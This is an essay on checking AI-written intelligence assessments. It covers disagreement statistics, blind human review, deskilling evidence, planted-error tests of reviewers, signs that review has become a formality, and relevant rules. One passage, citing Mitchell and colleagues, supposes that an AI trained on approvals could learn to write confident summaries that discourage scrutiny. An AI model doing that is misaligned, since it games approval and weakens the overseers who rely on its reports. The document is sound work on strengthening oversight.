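0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.275

So the human and the AI disagree on 27.5% of questions. The AI is wrong in 13.6% of these disagreements, or 3.75% of all questions. When they agree, it is wrong only 1.7% of the time. The AI is therefore about eight times as likely to be wrong when they disagree, although it is still right in more than six out of seven disagreements.

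If the agency investigates every disagreement, it will review three-quarters of the AI's errors, compared with just over a quarter if it checked the same number of answers at random. The human's answer is therefore a good guide to which of the AI's answers need checking, even though it is a poor substitute for the AI's answer.

The same figures show why a vote would be a mistake. If a second human, who is as accurate as the first and judges independently, also disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is wrong rises to 32%. The AI is more likely wrong than right only if at least three such people disagree with it.

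Shared errors and anchoring weaken the alarm in different ways. The table is based on 10,000 questions, of which the AI gets 500 wrong. Its figures for shared errors come from the earlier formula for how often the human and the AI are both wrong.

| Reviewer | Disagreements | AI errors among them | AI wrong when they disagree | AI wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,750 | 375 | 13.6% | 1.7% |
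| Errors correlate at 0.1 | 2,561 | 281 | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| Errors correlate at 0.3 | 2,184 | 92 | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Independent at first, then gives way in 80% of disagreements | 550 | 75 | 13.6% | 4.5% |

If the human's errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.3, disagreement is misleading as a warning, because the AI is slightly more likely to be right when the reviewer disagrees with it. The reviewer disagrees with 22% of the AI's right answers but only 18% of its wrong ones. This happens because the AI is so accurate. It makes few errors, mostly on questions the human also gets wrong, while the human makes many other mistakes. An agency with a very good AI therefore needs reviewers with different sources and methods even more than an agency with a mediocre AI does.

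Anchoring mainly makes disagreements less frequent. If a reviewer gives way in four out of five disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong, the AI is still wrong in 13.6% of those that remain. But only 75 of its 500 errors now cause a disagreement, compared with 375 before. The loss is smaller when reviewers can partly tell good advice from bad. At the rates Berger and colleagues measured, 300 of the 500 errors would still cause a disagreement, and the AI would be wrong in 16% of disagreements. The agency can avoid the loss altogether by using the blind answers.

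When a real person disagrees with the AI, the AI is more likely to be wrong, though this is a weaker signal than disagreement from the independent reviewer in the table. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, a person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. From their figures, the AI was wrong in roughly 38% of those cases and 15% of the rest. However, that AI was right only 77% of the time, and the table suggests that shared errors do more harm when the AI is more accurate.

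### The cost of false alarms

Even with an independent reviewer, the agency would carry out about seven investigations for every AI error it found. If each investigation takes two days, finding one error takes about 15 days of work, and six of the seven investigations delay an assessment that was right. Analysts who keep finding that the AI was right may also stop taking disagreements seriously.

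Investigators can waste time, and they can also introduce errors by overturning right answers. Suppose they correct 80% of the AI errors they examine, which adds 300 right answers per 10,000 questions. Overturning 12.6% of the 2,375 right answers that reach them would cancel that gain. If they overturn 5%, accuracy rises from 95% to 96.8%. An investigator should therefore reject the AI's answer only for a reason found in a source, such as the delivery address, and otherwise report the disagreement as unresolved.

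As the AI improves, a larger share of disagreements are false alarms. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the human still 75% of the time, the AI would be wrong in only 2.9% of disagreements, and the agency would need about 34 investigations, on average, to find one AI error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that checking a very accurate system can cost more than checking a worse one, because rare errors are easier to miss.

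When analysts are more accurate, a disagreement is much more likely to mean that the AI is wrong. If the human were right 90% of the time and the AI 95%, they would disagree on 14% of questions, and the AI would be wrong in 32% of those cases. The agency could also show each disputed question to a second blind analyst and investigate only if both analysts oppose the AI. With two independent analysts who are each right 75% of the time, this would cut investigations from 2,750 to 875 and still cover 281 of the AI's 500 errors. It would work less well in practice because people tend to make the same errors.

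Whether to pause before acting on the AI's answer depends on the harm each choice could do. If the AI is wrong in 13.6% of disagreements, a pause is worthwhile when acting on a wrong answer would do more than about six times as much harm as delaying action on a right one. Boarding a ship easily meets that test if the military could still stop the ship a day later. A routine summary of troop movements probably doesn't, so the agency could publish the AI's answer with a note that an analyst disagreed.

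## Keeping reviewers independent, and testing that they are

To check an AI's analysis independently, an agency has to pay an analyst to repeat it without seeing the AI's output. Few agencies can afford this for every draft, so most have to choose which questions deserve it. Agencies also need analysts who can still work without AI, and a way to test whether those analysts catch mistakes.

### What a blind review costs

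Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, the hybrid confirmation tree needed a second human in anywhere from 22% of cases, when people judged the tone of book reviews, to 49%, when they looked for fake hotel reviews. Every 100 cases therefore took 122 to 149 human judgements, compared with 100 when one person judged each case with AI advice.

The difference is much larger if the alternative is a quick critical reading. Suppose again that a fresh analysis takes three days and a critical reading takes half a day. Criticising 100 drafts takes 50 working days. Analysing the same 100 questions blind takes 300, plus 66 to 147 for tiebreakers at the rates above. The blind design therefore takes seven to nine times as many working days.

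An agency can save its best people for the disputed cases. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues found that people of middling accuracy did 9.7 points better than with AI advice when one of the most accurate people broke the ties, but 3.3 points worse when one of the least accurate did.

### Which questions to analyse blind

Suppose an agency's AI writes 400 drafts a year, 40 of them on questions where a mistake could do serious harm. The table compares three ways of rationing blind analysis, excluding the work of investigating any disagreements.

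| Design | Working days a year | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blind analysis of all 40 high-stakes questions | 120 | Can give a warning before every dangerous decision | No check on the other 360 drafts |
| Blind answers to the key judgements of those 40, at one day each | 40 | Covers the same decisions for a third of the cost | Less time to search for missing evidence |
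| Full blind analysis of 40 drafts drawn at random from all 400 | 120 | Shows how often people and AI disagree across all the work | Misses nine-tenths of the errors |

A random sample mainly provides information about the AI, and only a little. If the AI gets 5% of its drafts seriously wrong, a sample of 40 will contain about two such drafts. Finding two in 40 is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 17%.

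Limiting the blind analysis to key judgements is the best use of analysts' time, provided that nobody takes the questions from the AI's draft. In the Estmark example, a blind analyst asked only whether Norland would invade would have agreed with the draft, and the ships would have stayed in port. Whoever writes the questions should also judge the stakes before reading the draft, because a wrong draft can make a high-stakes question look minor.

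I would combine the three. The agency could get full blind analyses of ten of the high-stakes questions, chosen at random, and of 20 routine drafts. For the other 30 high-stakes questions, it could get blind answers to the key judgements. This also takes 120 days. It covers every dangerous decision, and analysts can't infer from an assignment that the AI has found something alarming.

### When the decision is due in hours

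When a minister must decide by this evening, there is no time for a three-day analysis, but an analyst can still record a blind answer in an hour or two by reading only the most important original reports. With six hours available, one person might spend the first half-hour writing the question and collecting those reports. Two analysts then read them separately for two hours, and each writes down a probability and the main reason for it. They spend the rest of the time comparing their answers with the AI's and reading the source its conclusion most depends on.

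This works only if someone suitable has not yet read the draft, so an agency that expects urgent questions should keep an analyst on call who does not read AI drafts during the shift. The analyst can start when the AI does, so the blind answer need not cause any delay unless it takes longer than the AI's draft.

If there isn't time even for this, one person should open the source behind the main claim, as officials eventually did with the Chinese ship. The assessment should then state that nobody has checked it independently, and the decision-maker should prefer a reversible action. The agency can still complete the blind analysis afterwards, since it may help with the next decision even if it comes too late for the first.

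### Does using AI make people worse at working without it?

A blind answer is useful only if the analyst can produce a good one. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues ran the study at four Polish centres, and Zhou (2025) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and doctors then used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

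The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

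The patients also differed, but one known difference makes the fall harder to explain, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The researchers still found lower detection after adjusting for differences like this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a better objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The number of advanced growths per examination hardly changed. But the number of adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that detection stayed the same.

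A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but this improvement did not clearly last after they stopped using it.

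The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after people stop using AI. An analyst who reads AI drafts on most days and does a blind analysis once a month is more like the Polish doctors.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of short-term harm, though on simple tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some of them with an AI chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these and the others solved 74%. In a second experiment, with 585 people and a fairer way of excluding those who could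 not do fractions, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers scored 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect motivation. They worked for about 15 minutes and lost nothing by giving up. Analysts have stronger reasons to persist, but they use AI for much longer.

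Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use evidence of this kind to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise a capable system get less practice at the underlying work and have less sense of what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train AI on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the AI may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

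A position paper addresses the objection that people will adapt to AI as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an AI agent asks them to authorise a long series of actions. This shows that supervising agents is harder, but not that people's ability to do it declines. The paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from students, programmers and self-reports. It gives an agency good reason to measure its analysts' unaided skill, but not to assume that they have lost it.

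### What analysts should still do without AI

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, doubt that AI harmed the doctors in the Polish study. They think the doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, which need not be harmful. They still recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

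Outside blind analyses, analysts can safely leave some work to AI, such as formatting or drawing charts. They most need to practise the tasks a reviewer falls back on when a draft is wrong.

| Task to do unaided | Mistake it helps a reviewer notice |
|---|---|
| Turn a minister's request into a precise question | The draft answers the wrong question |
| Search the files, including outside the obvious subject | The draft leaves out important evidence |
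| List possible explanations before reading anyone else's | The draft omits a hypothesis |
| Trace reports back to their original source | Two "separate" reports come from one person |
| Settle on a probability and defend it to a colleague | The draft is more confident than its evidence allows |

Nobody seems to have measured how often analysts need this practice. One complete unaided analysis every three months would be a reasonable start. Blind reviews count towards this, so some of the effort they require also serves as training. In an office of 20 analysts, the plan above would give each analyst about three unaided tasks a year.

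New analysts need more, because they may never acquire a skill that experienced colleagues only have to maintain. Working with AI seems to have taught the less experienced Norwegian doctors little that lasted, for example. New analysts could write their first assessments without AI and discuss them with a mentor.

An agency can't judge analysts' unaided skill from work they did with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did afterwards on their own. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes testing people who check factual claims on new claims, after a delay and without AI, and comparing them with people who spent the same time practising unaided. An agency could adapt this for analysts by giving both groups a new question a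 month later. It should also say whether they may use the ordinary search system, because finding evidence and interpreting it are different skills.

### Planted errors

Even a skilled analyst may stop checking carefully after 50 good drafts in a row. The most direct test is to put a deliberate mistake in a draft and see whether the analyst catches it.

For decades, airports have tested screeners by occasionally adding a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then telling the screener whether they caught it. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, British regulations provide for such images when screening cabin baggage. QinetiQ, a contractor that has supported the system for over 20 years, reviews the images for quality.

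False threats are useful only if people respond to them as they would to real ones. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned an experiment for the US aviation regulator to check this by comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and fictional threats. An agency can run a similar check by mixing planted errors with real mistakes from old AI drafts. If reviewers catch far more of the planted errors, those errors are too easy to spot.

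Planted errors are best modeled on mistakes the agency's AI has actually made. Each error should change the conclusion if the reviewer misses it, because reviewers who are given drafts full of wrong dates learn to look for wrong dates. A specialist who knows that the draft contains an error should also be able to find it in the time available.

False statements are the easiest errors to plant. To test a reviewer of the Estmark draft, someone could change the number of returning battalions from 9 to 12. Omissions take more work, because deleting a paragraph often leaves traces, such as a later sentence that refers to it. A cleaner method is to remove the report about the hired ferries from the AI's files before the AI writes the draft, while keeping it in the files the reviewer can search. To plant a draft that omits a hypothesis, the tester can tell the AI to consider only a land invasion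 and then remove that instruction from the record the reviewer sees.

The planter should write down in advance what counts as a catch. In the ferry example, the reviewer might pass either by finding the report or by objecting that the draft does not consider an attack from the sea. A vague remark that "more evidence would be useful" should not count.

A planted error could do great harm if it reached the minister. The agency should store the correct version separately, make one person responsible for restoring it, and block the draft's release until that person has signed off. It should not plant errors in urgent drafts. It also has to delete the false version from its archives, or an AI may later cite it as fact. Reviewers should know that the agency plants errors, but not where.

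### Measuring independence as well as vigilance

Reviewers also need drafts without planted errors, since someone who rejects everything will catch every mistake. Comparing a reviewer's error rates on wrong and correct drafts also tests whether the check is independent. For example, a reviewer who passes 6 of 30 wrong drafts and rejects 3 of 30 correct ones has error rates of 20% and 10%. This difference suggests that the check is not independent, although a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

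The questions with wrong drafts may just be harder, so the agency also needs results from analysts who answered the same questions without seeing the drafts.

Planted errors are much less useful for detecting shared error, because a person chose the mistake and it may not be one that the AI and the analysts would both make. To detect shared error, the agency needs old questions that the AI got wrong and whose answers are now known. It can give these questions, without the AI's draft, to analysts who don't remember the case, and count how often they make the same mistake as the AI.

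### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, but luck may have raised or lowered that result. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 61% to 92%, so the reviewer might miss as few as one error in 13 or well over one in three.

A perfect score also doesn't show that a reviewer catches every error. If m is the true chance of missing an error, the chance of catching all of n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors therefore has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of catching all 30 in a test. As a rule of thumb, catching all n errors rules out miss rates above roughly 3/n, which is 10% here.

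| Planted errors | Plausible catch rate after catching 80% | Highest plausible miss rate after missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% to 92% | about 10% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | about 3% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% | about 1% |

These figures assume that the errors are separate tests of similar difficulty. Thirty errors in five drafts give less information, because a reviewer who is tired while reading one draft may miss every error in it.

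Airports have the same problem, although their screeners see far more images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results to get enough data, using a large and representative set of threats, and allowing for how difficult each threat is. Each screener needs to see about 100 reasonably challenging false images before their score becomes reliable. An analyst might take several years to review 100 planted errors.

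An agency should therefore use planted errors mainly to judge its review process. If ten analysts are each tested on ten planted errors, the 100 results are enough to show whether reviewers in general catch most omissions, but not whether one analyst is better than another. Disciplining an analyst for missing two out of five would be unfair and statistically unsound. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the agency needs about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it.

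Rare errors are also a difficulty because screeners become less inclined to report threats when threats are rare, and they miss a larger share of them. Suppose an analyst reads 200 drafts a year and the AI gets one in 50 seriously wrong, so the analyst sees about four real errors. If the agency plants errors in 30 of the drafts, about one in six is wrong, and the analyst has much more reason to be suspicious.

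The measured catch rate then applies to an analyst who expects frequent mistakes. This helps if the agency keeps planting errors, because the extra suspicion also helps analysts catch real ones. But if the agency tests everyone for a month and then stops, the measured rate will probably overstate how many errors analysts catch during the rest of the year. The extra suspicion can also produce more false alarms, which is another reason to record what reviewers do with correct drafts.

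### Signs that review has become a formality

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs that an agency can look for in its ordinary records between tests. Reviewers may spend less and less time on each draft while approving just as many, or take no longer over complicated drafts than simple ones. They may disagree with the AI less often as the day goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

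For intelligence reviews, I would add a few others:

- The log shows that reviewers approve drafts without opening any of the original reports.
- Objections concern wording and layout but never change a key judgement.
- Analysts explain their changes of mind by calling the draft "thorough" or "persuasive", without naming a source.
- Nobody can remember the last disagreement that went to a third analyst. The FBI's fingerprint unit was in this position before the Mayfield case.

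Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Fewer objections may mean that the AI has improved, and shorter reviews may mean that analysts have learned where to look. Planted errors help to distinguish these explanations from a decline in the quality of review. If reviewers work faster but catch as many planted errors as before, there is little to worry about. If they catch fewer, the agency should reduce their workload or move them to unaided work for a while.

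The records lose their value if managers turn them into targets. Analysts who know that their managers count opened documents will open documents just to raise the count, and a quota for objections will produce trivial ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use against staff. They recommend giving reviews only to people who don't benefit from approval, and dropping targets for the volume of work. Even a well-trained analyst who must clear ten drafts a day will probably approve most of them.

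### What existing rules require

Existing rules cover parts of this, but none of those below requires reviewers to record a blind answer or tests them with planted errors.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies. Its 2015 text, since amended on technical points, requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Agencies must also evaluate their products against these standards.

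A draft that meets all of them is easier to review, because the reader can see what each judgement depends on. But the independence the directive requires is freedom from political pressure, which doesn't prevent anchoring. An AI can also write a paragraph on alternatives that satisfies an evaluator but omits the correct alternative. Evaluators under the directive examine the finished product, so they can't tell whether its reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

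Newer proposals address AI directly. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, by Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University, appeared in June 2026 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. It recommends that agencies (1) mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts, (2) require dissent and alternative analysis, (3) use several AI models alongside human judgement, (4) train analysts in AI's weaknesses, and (5) keep audit logs and review failures. These are Pfaff's personal views, not CIA policy.

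Marking AI's contribution would have shown the commanders in the Chinese ship case where the central finding came from. The logs would also supply most of the warning signs described above. Using several models is less promising, because they often make the same mistakes. Pfaff asks how agencies can keep analysts from losing their skills, but the recommendations do not include regular practice without AI. They also leave open whether a dissenter should read the draft first.

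In the September issue's *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin describes intelligence itself as delegation, since policymakers rely on intelligence officers to observe and interpret things the policymakers cannot examine themselves. If the officers in turn rely on AI, the policymakers are a step further from the evidence and even less able to notice that a check was only a formality.

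Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (their tendency to rely on the system too much), and disregard or override its output. Awareness is a weak protection, given how little warnings and training helped in the experiments.

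The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can make exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. But both people know which match the system has proposed. If this gives their errors a correlation of 0.3, the share that gets past both rises to 8.8%.

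The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification, so anyone relying on Article 14 should check the current timetable. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Most intelligence assessments therefore fall outside it, although a police force using the same software to identify a suspect could be covered. An intelligence agency can still adopt the two-person rule voluntarily, and the rule would work better if the agency hid the AI's answer from at least one reviewer until that reviewer had recorded their own.
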